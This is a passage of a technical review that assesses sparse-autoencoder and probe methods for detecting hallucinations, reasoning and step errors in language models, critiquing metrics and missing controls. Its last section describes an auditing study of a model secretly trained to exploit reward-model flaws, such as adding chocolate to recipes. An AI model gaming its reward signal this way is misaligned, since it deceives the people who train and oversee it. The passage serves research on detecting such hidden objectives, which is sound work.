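Other detectors look for claims that a supplied document doesn't support. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a language model receives passages from a search and has to answer from them. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the passages or goes beyond them. Support is related to correctness but isn't the same, because the passages can contain errors or leave out true facts.

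*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a hallucination detector called RAGLens. It max-pools the latents over the answer, keeps the 1,000 with the most mutual information with the label, and learns a separate curve for how each latent's value affects the risk of a hallucination. It then sums these curves to make its prediction. On two benchmarks and two Llama 2 models, its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for the best earlier methods.

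RAGLens combines evidence from many latents. One latent in Llama 3.1 8B responds to ages and dates that the passages don't mention, and raises the predicted risk that the answer is unfaithful. Another responds to important words that the answer shares with the passages, and lowers that risk. In two examples, setting the first latent to a high value made the model write "unspecified" where it would otherwise have invented an age or a date. Both latents are useful for detecting particular errors, but neither represents faithfulness in general.

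A detector can score well on RAGTruth, one of the benchmarks, just by identifying the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) points out that RAGTruth mixes three tasks with very different hallucination rates. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of descriptions of businesses contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. The best earlier detector, which RAGLens later beat, scored 0.73 to 0.75.

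This shortcut doesn't explain all of RAGLens's success, because with Llama 2 7B it also scored 0.82 to 0.88 when Xiong and colleagues trained and tested it within a single task. But those tests seem to include answers from several language models. If some of these models hallucinate more than others, a detector could also raise its score by recognising which model wrote the answer.

Dubanowska and colleagues report that a probe on latents did worse than logistic regression on raw activations for Llama 2 7B on all of RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.80. Within each task, the two were within about 0.02 of each other. The published precision and recall show that the latent probe flagged 193 of 226 hallucinated answers and passed 127 of 224 faithful ones. Those two rates average 0.71, so the figure reported as AUROC is actually *balanced accuracy*, the average share of each class that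 a classifier gets right. The figure for logistic regression appears to be balanced accuracy too.

RAGLens's balanced accuracy for the same model and benchmark is 0.76, so it beat the other latent probe but not logistic regression on raw activations. The comparison slightly favours logistic regression, because its figure comes from the best layer. Even so, a simple linear probe is a much stronger baseline than most of the methods in the RAGLens paper.

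Xiong and colleagues also replaced the latents with coordinates of the raw activation and kept the rest of their method the same. The two versions did about equally well with many inputs, but the raw version got worse faster as the number of inputs fell, especially on datasets with only one task. This fits the idea that the latents concentrate information that is already in the activation. But single coordinates are a weak baseline, since a linear probe can combine all of them into one direction.

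Their detector also worked better when it used the latents' values from before the activation function, which sets many of them to zero. On a set of meeting summaries, balanced accuracy with Llama 3.2 1B was 0.69 with the pre-activation values and 0.56 with the final ones. Some of the useful information was therefore in values that the sparse code discards.

Results on new data vary widely. After training on RAGTruth, RAGLens with Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.80 on two other datasets. When trained on a dataset of news summaries and tested on RAGTruth, it scored only 0.53, and the Llama 2 13B version scored 0.47. Dubanowska and colleagues found that probes on latents and on raw activations both performed near chance when trained on RAGTruth and tested on another set of questions.

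Some of the failures may be due to the threshold rather than a lack of information in the latents. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained their latent probe on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another, it flagged nearly every answer in all six combinations. Flagging nearly everything gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, even if the probe's scores rank hallucinated answers above faithful ones. Xiong and colleagues measured the ranking and found that transfer depended on the tasks. With Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.83 on question answering, but one trained on business descriptions scored only 0.54 on summaries.

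## Do reasoning latents track reasoning or its wording?

A model can reason carefully and still be wrong, or guess the right answer without reasoning. Several groups have looked for latents that are active when a model reasons, whether or not it is right. They usually do this by comparing activations on two kinds of text, such as worked solutions and ordinary web pages.

But models also write differently when they reason. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, often uses words like "wait" and "maybe". A latent that activates on such words could be mistaken for one that tracks reasoning.

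### Latents that are active around reasoning words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used this wording as a guide. They studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek fine-tuned to reason like R1. They trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on layer 19, using equal parts chat conversations and R1's reasoning traces.

To choose the words, they compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and looked for words that R1 used much more often. They kept ten that they took as signs of uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Their examples of such words include "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however". They then gave each latent $i$ a score:

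$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = r_i\,H_i^{0.7} - o_i$$

- $r_i$ is the latent's share of all latents' average activity near the ten words, from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it.
- $o_i$ is its share of the activity everywhere else.
- $H_i$ measures how evenly its activity near the words is spread over the ten. It is 1 if the latent is equally active near all of them and 0 if it is active near only one.

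A latent that is active near only one word, such as "wait," therefore can't score above zero. One that is equally active near two of the words keeps 43% of $r_i$, and one equally active near five keeps 78%. A latent that responds to the whole vocabulary would score very well.

Galichin and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring latents, read the texts on which each was active, and looked at which output tokens it promoted. They kept 46 that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

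### What steering these latents changed

The researchers steered the model by adding each latent's decoder direction, scaled to twice the latent's highest observed value. On MATH-500, nine of the 46 latents raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. They then tested the nine best, along with latent 3942, which shortened the model's responses, on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy based on a majority vote over four responses.

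| Steered latent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Reasoning length on MATH-500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

Six of the seven latents in the published table improved accuracy on all three benchmarks. The abstract reports a 2.2-point gain with 20.5% longer reasoning, but these numbers come from different latents. Latent 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points with about 5% more text, while latent 16778 made the reasoning 20.5% longer and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The largest improvement on AIME came from latent 61104, which made the reasoning slightly shorter, so extra length can't explain all the gains.

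The gains are less certain than they look. On AIME, the rise to 66.7% means 20 problems solved instead of 16. Galichin and colleagues also chose the latents by how accurate the model was on MATH-500 when steered with them, which biases the gains on that benchmark upwards. All the latents are compared with the same unsteered baseline, so a baseline score that was low by chance would make them all look better. The main results also don't include steering along unrelated directions, so they don't show how much any disturbance of this size would change accuracy.

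To test when these latents appear, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued training it on other combinations of model and text. They counted a latent as present if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. With ordinary text, none of the 46 latents was present for either the original model or the reasoning model. With reasoning traces, 4% were present for the original model and 51% or 60% for the reasoning model, depending on the order of training.

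The original model was given the same words, so this is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the latents just detect words in the input. But fine-tuning trained the model to write those words as well as to reason, so a latent that prepares the model to write "wait" would show the same pattern.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found latents in the same reasoning model that promote "wait" and others that suppress it. These latents are active before the word appears, so they can't be detecting it. They might represent a decision to reconsider, or only a tendency to write "wait".

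*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also selects latents by the words they promote, but it then ranks them by how well they control reasoning. It keeps only the latents that promote keywords for a reasoning strategy, less than 1% of the total, and ranks these by how well each one controls that strategy. Steering with the best ones moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to right ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. This result is useful even if the latents work by changing the wording.

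### Latents for whole steps

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid choosing words in advance. They gave a small DeepSeek reasoning model 500 maths problems, split its responses into steps at the line breaks, and recorded the activation at each break. They then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on only these activations.

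GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (re-examining an earlier step), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. On a two-dimensional map of the decoder directions, the latents most active on reflection and backtracking formed fairly tight clusters, while those for other steps were scattered. Reflection and backtracking were less distinct from each other than from the rest. The autoencoder learned without labels, but the researchers needed them to find these clusters. GPT-5 read the text of each step, so its labels could partly depend on the wording.

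To test the effect on the model, Zhang and colleagues averaged the directions specific to reflection into one vector $w$ of length one. They removed it from the activation $h$ at the end of each step:

$$h' = h - w\,(w \cdot h)$$

The model then wrote fewer self-checking phrases and shorter responses. Strengthening the vector had the opposite effect. In their worked example, the final answer was the same each time. They also report a group of directions related to confidence, and steering with those made the model's responses sound more confident. This doesn't show that the model had become more certain or more accurate.

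Zhang and colleagues took the reflection vector from the model's final layer. If they also applied it there, as seems likely, the edit could change only the next token's probabilities, because no later layer or position uses that layer's output. At a line break, the next token is the first word of the next step, so removing the vector would make the model less likely to start a step with a word like "wait". The rest of the step would follow from the new first word, so the vector would control reflection only through this choice of wording.

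More reflective wording also doesn't guarantee better reasoning. When *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the most active latents in a larger DeepSeek reasoning model, the model wrote longer but less informative continuations, with more remarks about its own thinking. The edits also disrupted the formatting of equations and final answers.

### Three criteria and 100 candidates

Ma and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that a sparse code can keep a recurring cue and lose more varied structure, tested such latents directly. They require a genuine reasoning latent to meet three criteria:

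- *Reasoning specificity:* it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- *Non-spurious correlation:* it stays inactive on text that contains typical reasoning phrases but no reasoning.
- *Semantic invariance:* it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

They tested 22 combinations of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. For each, they took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of general text, each at most 64 tokens long. They recorded each latent's highest value in every passage and usually kept the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's *d* as candidates. In the main experiments, the candidates' average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the candidates met the first criterion reasonably well.

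The candidate reasoning latents depended heavily on the dataset. One reasoning dataset contained maths problems and the other contained general questions. A general reasoning latent should rank highly on both, but for the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents on one dataset were also in the top 100 on the other.

This method of selection also favours style over reasoning. The general text came from the Pile, which includes academic writing, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of its passages may contain reasoning. A latent that tracked reasoning faithfully would be active on those passages too, which would lower its *d* relative to a latent that tracked only the style of a chain of thought. The experiments therefore test the latents that researchers usually pick, and one that tracks reasoning better could rank lower. Passages of about 50 words also leave little room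 for a long argument.

Even when both sides of a comparison contain reasoning, latents can separate them by something other than the quality of the reasoning. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared solutions that had received high and low rewards during reinforcement learning. A small set of latents separated the two groups well, but mostly by whether the model had finished its solution. Among the good solutions, 99% had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A classifier that used only the words of the solutions had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83.

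### Adding a few words to ordinary text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues added reasoning words to text without reasoning.

1. For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning text.
2. They added a few of these to ordinary passages in eight different ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or replacing existing words.
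3. They compared the latent's values on 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages, using Cohen's *d*.
4. They classified the latent by the largest of the eight effects.

The table gives the results for the 14 main combinations. The middle column assumes that the values follow bell curves.

| Class | Cohen's *d* | Chance that an altered passage scores above an unaltered one | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
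| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | Below 56% | 10–55% |

The paper's main finding is that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to the added tokens, but this range combines the first three classes, and effects in the weak class can be barely above chance. At the strictest threshold, the range is 23% to 66%, so most candidates are strongly token-driven in some models but not in all. The additional models in the appendix had lower rates, with 26% and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% to 8% for two Gemma 2 models.

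Taking the largest of eight effects raises the count of token-driven latents, mainly because a latent is counted if any one of the eight methods works on it. Chance adds few latents to the count. With 500 passages in each group, additions that have no effect would give values of *d* with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the largest of eight would reach 0.2 for fewer than 1% of latents.

A bigger gap is that Ma and colleagues didn't include a control with random tokens. Adding any words to a passage disturbs it. In the one combination where they compared the eight methods, putting tokens at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of latents, and activations at the start of a text can be unusual, like the enormous first-token values in GPT-2. Inserting random tokens in the same positions would show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

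The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In the same combination, the candidates' mean value was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the additions and 558 on reasoning text, so the added tokens closed 94% of the gap. A few very large activations account for much of this apparent match. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the tokens closed only 36% of the gap.

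### Counterexamples from a language model

Latents that didn't respond to added tokens were given a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, used the texts that most activated a latent to generate a hypothesis about what the latent detects. In each round, it then wrote five candidates for each of two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is text without reasoning on which the latent reaches at least half of its highest value on reasoning text. A false negative is a paraphrase of reasoning text on which the latent stays below 5% of that value. The search stopped once it had found three of each, or after ten rounds.

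Latent 4010 in the smaller Gemma 3 model is a clear case. It is active on a solution to a problem in which Olivia has 7 marbles and finds 2 more. The solution contains planning phrases like "First, I need to".

- *False positive:* the latent is just as active on a passage that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and goes on about crumbs from dinner.
- *False negative:* it is almost inactive on a paraphrase that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", adds the 2 and gets 9.

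The paraphrase contains the same calculation, and the passage about crumbs contains none. This latent follows the phrase.

In the main experiments, 364 latents had not responded to the added tokens. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them, 236 of which Gemini classified with high confidence. They found no genuine reasoning latents in this group, or among another 117 latents from the appendix models.

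Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. One supposed false positive contains simple reasoning. It begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and the speaker then looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre is low. In another, someone works out how to escape before the guards return. Some paraphrases also drop the reasoning they should preserve. One replaces a plan for supporting several languages with the assertion "Mere translation fails to achieve true multilingual support", followed by a claim about software architecture.

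### Could any latent pass?

Ma and colleagues don't report a positive control, such as a latent or labelled probe that is known to track a property across different wordings and that passes the same tests. Without one, the result of zero out of 248 could mean either that none of the latents tracks reasoning or that the search would reject any latent, even one that does.

A persistent search can defeat a good but imperfect latent. Suppose a latent responds correctly to 90% of the texts that Gemini writes as false positives, and its errors are independent. Over ten rounds, Gemini writes 50 of these texts and has an 89% chance of finding three that fool the latent, which is enough for the latent to fail.

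In practice, the latents failed much faster than that. The paper gives the number of rounds for 153 of them, and for 75% of those, the search ended within two rounds. By then, Gemini had written at most ten texts of each kind, and at least three of each had worked. These latents were making far more than occasional mistakes. However, Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification, so people should check a sample of both.

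A simple positive control would be a probe trained with labels to detect one kind of reasoning, such as backtracking. If the search found counterexamples for the probe as quickly as for the latents, its results would be weak evidence that the latents don't track reasoning.

### Steering points in both directions

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked latents. Steering with one reduced accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%, and steering with another reduced it to 20.2%. On AIME, the same two latents reduced accuracy from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0%. The third reduced GPQA accuracy by 4.6 points and had no effect on AIME.

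The abstract calls these "minimal changes", which is wrong for two of the three latents. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. This shows how much damage strong steering can do, but it is weak evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning.

Galichin and colleagues used the same formula and strength and saw improvements. The two results are compatible because the models differ, and because Galichin and colleagues first screened 46 latents for their effect on accuracy, while Ma and colleagues took the top three by Cohen's *d*. Ma and colleagues offer another explanation for such gains. Steering with a latent for "wait" would make the model write "wait" more often, and the model would then check its work because it usually does so after that word, even though the latent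 itself contains nothing about checking.

Galichin and colleagues could answer this with three experiments:

- They could apply the added-token and paraphrase tests to their own 46 latents. Ma and colleagues used the same autoencoder but ranked its latents differently, so their results don't settle whether those 46 would pass.
- They could steer the model while preventing it from writing the ten reasoning words. If accuracy still rose, those words couldn't be the whole explanation.
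- They could insert "wait" into the model's output at the rate that steering produces, without changing any activations. If accuracy rose by the same amount, the latent would add nothing beyond the word.

They could also object that Ma and colleagues gave the model finished text to read, whereas steering acts on a model while it solves a problem. A latent might help the model plan its next step in a solution and also respond to "First, I need to" when the model reads about housework. That latent would fail the second criterion but still be part of how the model reasons.

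Ma and colleagues accept much of this and limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast. Some latents could mix wording with reasoning, and information about reasoning could be spread over many latents or take a non-linear form. Yang and colleagues predicted the correctness of steps from many latents together, which fits the possibility that the information is spread out.

### Averaging over longer passages

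The *Mean-Chunk* autoencoder in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, then encodes and reconstructs that average rather than each token's activations.

Averaging changes which properties the autoencoder benefits most from representing. Suppose a word shifts the activation by 1 at a single token in a 128-token chunk. It shifts the average by only 1/128, so leaving it out adds 1/16,384 as much squared error as it would without averaging. A property that shifts every activation in the chunk by 1 still shifts the average by 1. In practice, the difference is smaller because attention carries some information about a word to later tokens, but averaging still favours properties that last for a whole passage.

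Wang and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Qwen3.5-9B with unlabelled general text. They had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning, backtracking and generalising from examples. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose one latent and kept the other 100 for testing. A latent counted as detecting a passage if its value exceeded a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents reached.

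The language model also rewrote the topic of each test passage in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed its typical words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". The other kept those words but removed the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of passages that backtrack without the typical words, while the latents of two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. The token-level result is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that ordinary latents which seem to detect backtracking mostly miss it once the wording changes. The Mean-Chunk result shows that an autoencoder trained without labels can do much better.

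The comparison is biased against the token-level latents, though. Wang and colleagues built the rewritten passages using the words on which those latents had been most active, removing them from the passages with reasoning and keeping them in the passages without it. They didn't identify the words that most affect the chunk-level latents. A fairer test would do so and treat those words the same way.

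The results also depend on how passages are scored. When Wang and colleagues pooled one token-level autoencoder's values over 128-token chunks, its backtracking latent correctly rejected 24 percentage points more of the passages without reasoning but detected 31 points fewer of the original passages.

Across all five kinds of reasoning, the advantage is smaller than the backtracking result suggests. Wang and colleagues scored latents by averaging the share of reworded reasoning they detected and the share of passages without reasoning they rejected. The two token-level autoencoders scored 46.6% and 25.9%. A latent that was never active would score 50%, because it would detect nothing and reject everything. Three versions of a combined design, which also predicts the average activation of a neighbouring passage, scored 59.2% to 64.0%. The combined design's latents track something beyond the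 typical words, but not very reliably.

The latents may still track something simpler than reasoning. The backtracking passages describe someone who meets an obstacle and changes a plan, so a latent for setbacks could detect many of them. Wang and colleagues tested the latents while the model read passages, not while it changed its own approach to a problem. They also didn't test whether the latents distinguish a sensible change of plan from a foolish one.

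Running Gemini's counterexample search on the Mean-Chunk backtracking latent would be useful for both papers. If the latent passed, the search would have the positive control it lacks, and the case for chunk-level training would be much stronger. If the latent failed, the counterexamples would show which words or themes it depends on.

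## Do labels or other training targets recover what reconstruction omits?

End-to-end training optimizes an autoencoder to preserve the language model's predictions instead of its activations, and step-level and chunk-level autoencoders encode longer stretches of text. None of these changes adds correctness labels to the loss. Other methods depart further from the original design. Some assign labels to certain latents, some train a sparse network to predict a component's output, and some replace the sparse code with written text. Others study the model's own neurons without training a second network.

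### Autoencoders with labelled slots

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained part of an autoencoder with labels and the rest without them. (They are a different team from the one that built the step-level autoencoder.) They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people to answer questions about six kinds of fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The label for each question was the kind of fact it asked for.

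Their autoencoder has 10,000 free latents and six *concept slots*, one for each kind of fact. It first learns to reconstruct activations without labels. A second stage then adds three terms to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{separate}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{value}}$$

- $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty.
- $L_{\text{align}}$ turns the six slot values into probabilities and is small when the labelled slot has a high probability. If that slot has the value 3 and the others are 0, its probability is 0.80 and the term is 0.22. If all six are equal, the term is 1.79.
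- $L_{\text{separate}}$ penalises slots and free latents that rise and fall together, so that the free latents don't duplicate the concepts.
- $L_{\text{value}}$ is small when a small network can predict the first token of the right answer from the value of the labelled slot.

The label term removes the bias against small directions because it penalises a slot for failing to identify its concept, however little the concept changes the activation. But training a slot on labels is almost the same as training a linear probe, since a slot multiplies the activation by one row of weights and sets negative results to zero. The autoencoder mainly adds a decoder direction for each concept, which researchers can use for steering.

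In layer 6, the right slot was the most active one on every held-out question with familiar wording and on 91.2% of questions with new wording, compared with 16.7% for guessing. To test whether the slots could control the model's answers, Yang and colleagues asked about one fact and added the decoder direction of another fact's slot. For example, when they asked for a birth date and added the university direction, the model answered "Wesleyan University". They counted this as a success only if the model gave the second fact correctly for that person.

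Swaps succeeded 84.7% of the time at the best strength. The abstract gives 94.8%, but two of the paper's tables give the lower figure, and the error counts match it. Success fell to 54% at half that strength and 23% at five times it, so the range of useful strengths is narrow.

Good detection didn't guarantee control. Without the separation term, the right slot was still the most active on 68.9% of newly worded questions, but only 4.6% of swaps worked. Removing $L_{\text{value}}$ reduced slot accuracy to 17.2%, even though the loss still included the label term, which directly trains slot accuracy. This suggests that the training is fragile.

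The gap between detection and control was much larger on two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The autoencoder had 20 slots, one for each relation, and 100,000 free latents. The model wrote the intermediate person and then the final one, and the correct slot was always the most active at both steps. But at most 7.86% of swaps worked, compared with about 1.5% to 2.7% for an ordinary autoencoder. A linear probe that identified the relation almost perfectly also gave poor control. Yang and colleagues think this is because the edit changes one token position, while the final answer also depends on what attention brings in from earlier positions.

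G-SAE, a supervised design that Härle and colleagues published in 2025, also ties latents to labelled concepts. According to the AlignSAE paper, G-SAE's evaluation scored how cleanly single latents matched concepts and didn't cover multi-step questions. AlignSAE has therefore been tested in more ways, but that doesn't show that its slots are better than G-SAE's.

### What naming the concepts costs

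Labels restrict the slots to concepts that somebody thought of in advance. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 that encodes readable text, a concept they would probably not have thought to label. AlignSAE's free latents can still learn such concepts, but they have the same problems as any other unsupervised latents.

Each concept also needs enough examples. With 91 relations from a public database, the right slot was most active in 98.7% of training cases but only 75.7% of cases with new wording or new people. Two relations, with only four and six entities, did noticeably worse than the rest.

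A correctness slot, like a probe, could learn a spurious clue such as length or completeness. It would then arguably be more misleading than an unnamed latent, because its clear name would come from the researcher rather than from a test of what it detects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between slots and concepts comes from the supervised training and need not reflect how the model organises those concepts.

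Their labels describe what a question asks for, not whether the model answers it correctly. On questions with new wording, the right slot was the most active 91.2% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 80.9% of the time. So on at least 10% of these questions, the model answered incorrectly even though the right slot was the most active.

Researchers could easily train a slot for correctness on the activations at the end of right and wrong answers to the same questions. Since a slot is nearly a linear probe, it would probably detect correctness about as well as a probe does. Researchers would build one for its decoder direction, which they could use to test whether the model relies on the signal. The two-step results suggest that even a slot with perfect detection could fail that test.

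### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but its target is the output of an MLP instead of the input $x$ that it receives:

$$L = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b)\|_2^2$$

Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on general web text. Each has 131,072 latents and keeps the 128 largest on each token. The training objective doesn't include correctness either, and leaving out a direction still adds little to the loss if the MLP's output varies little along it.

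The new target makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. Suppose latent $i$ in an early layer has value $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer has encoder weights $e_j$. If we ignore the model's normalisation steps, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

If $z_i$ is 5 and the dot product is 0.4, latent $i$ contributes 2. Ordinary autoencoders at two different layers don't give such a simple formula, because the MLPs between them transform the activation non-linearly. Transcoders replace those MLPs, so researchers can trace the influence through the transcoders' latents.

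Zhao and colleagues used this to check reasoning one step at a time:

1. They took the last token of a reasoning step and up to ten of the model's most likely next tokens.
2. They traced which latents and input tokens had influenced those predictions, and drew the result as a graph.
3. They kept the parts of the graph that accounted for most of the influence, for example 80%.
4. They reduced the graph to summary numbers, such as how many latents were active in each layer, how strong they were, how densely they were connected and how uncertain the model was about the next token.
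5. They trained a classifier on these numbers, with labels for right and wrong steps.

Only the last stage uses information about whether a step is correct. The table compares this classifier with the best of ten other methods and with a linear probe on the raw activations averaged over the step. The last column is calculated from the published error rates, for a threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps.

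| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, linear probe | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | about 400 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | about 32 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | about 12 |

The AUROC of 0.92 for arithmetic is high, but errors are so rare that most alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

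### Does the graph contain something a probe can't find?

Like a sparse code, the graph can't add information to the activations and weights it comes from, but it could make that information easier to use. The linear probe's weak results are only limited evidence for this, because the probe looks like a poor baseline. On two of the three tasks, it did best on the embedding layer, where the model hasn't yet done any computation and the only information available is which tokens the step contained. Tillman and Mossing, among others, got much better results from linear probes on answers to factual questions.

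The strongest baseline on arithmetic and school maths was a formula applied to the model's output scores, which uses no correctness labels, so some of the graph classifier's lead may come from having labels. A fairer comparison would train the same classifier on raw activations from every layer at the last token, where the graph starts. The type of classifier doesn't seem to matter much, since a plain logistic regression on the same summary numbers had an AUROC of 0.76, 0.90 and 0.74 on the three tasks.

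Another result makes it less clear that the graph shows the mistake itself. Zhao and colleagues also drew each graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being classified. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic but stayed at 0.70 on school maths. The earlier graph might contain a plan that leads to a mistake, or just signs that the next step is hard, but it can't contain a mistake the model hasn't made yet. So on school maths, the classifier may be predicting which steps are likely to go wrong rather than recognising mistakes.

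Difficulty matters in these data. The model solved 95% of arithmetic problems with three operators and 53% of those with ten. However, the classifier kept its lead when problems with five, seven and ten operators were tested separately, so the total number of operators can't explain all of that lead. Comparing right and wrong versions of the same step would settle whether difficulty explains the rest.

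The school-maths labels are also somewhat uncertain, because they came from a language model alone. For the synthetic tasks, the researchers kept only the labels on which a program and the language model agreed. In a check on the synthetic tasks, people agreed with the model on 84.1% of steps, but most steps are correct, so much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between people was somewhat higher, at 0.42.

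### Errors look different in different tasks

Classifiers trained on one task mostly didn't work on the others, which is evidence against a general signature of faulty reasoning in the graphs. The arithmetic classifier had an AUROC of 0.57 on school maths, worse than the best unlabelled method, and the logic classifier had 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Transfer between the two synthetic tasks was better, at 0.62 and 0.70.

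A classifier trained on all three tasks together scored 0.65 on logic, 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on school maths. One classifier can therefore learn to detect several kinds of error, but only if it sees labelled examples of each. These results fit a model with many task-specific error signals better than one with a single general signal.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected two mistakes by editing a latent. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph showed a strongly active latent associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, the model mishandled the minus sign in −(5 + 4 × 9) and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication latent, the model gave the correct answer, −41.

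These latents concern multiplication rather than correctness. One repair needed less multiplication and the other needed more, so neither edit would be a general fix for errors. The first latent was in the last layer, so editing it probably worked the way removing Zhang and colleagues' reflection vector did, by changing the first word of the step (here from "Multiply" to "Add"). Two hand-picked examples don't show how often such edits succeed or how often they would break a correct solution.

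The method takes a lot of compute. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end GPUs, and every reasoning step needs its own graph. Zhao and colleagues present it as a tool for studying errors and say it is impractical for everyday checking.

### An autoencoder that writes text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the sparse code with a few paragraphs of English. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $t$. The *reconstructor* receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average error small:

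$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{Reconstructor}(t)\|_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Without preliminary training, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore started both models as copies of the language model under study and first trained them on another Claude model's summaries of the input text. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and the full training raised that to between 60% and 80%. The method needs no labels for what an activation means, but the summaries influence what the explanations look like.

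The loss is still squared error, so leaving out a property with little variance still adds little to the loss. Rare properties should be at less of a disadvantage, though, because the verbalizer can describe them with words it has already learned and doesn't need a separate latent for each one.

An auditing experiment gives some evidence for this. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The researchers trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't mention these flaws. AI agents with access to the natural language autoencoder's explanations could trace the odd behaviour to its cause. The sparse autoencoder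 had latents for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for exploiting reward models.

The comparison somewhat favors the verbalizer over the sparse autoencoder, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit and its weights already contained knowledge of the flaws. The results also depended on the layer, since explanations from a later layer mentioned the individual habits but not the reward models.

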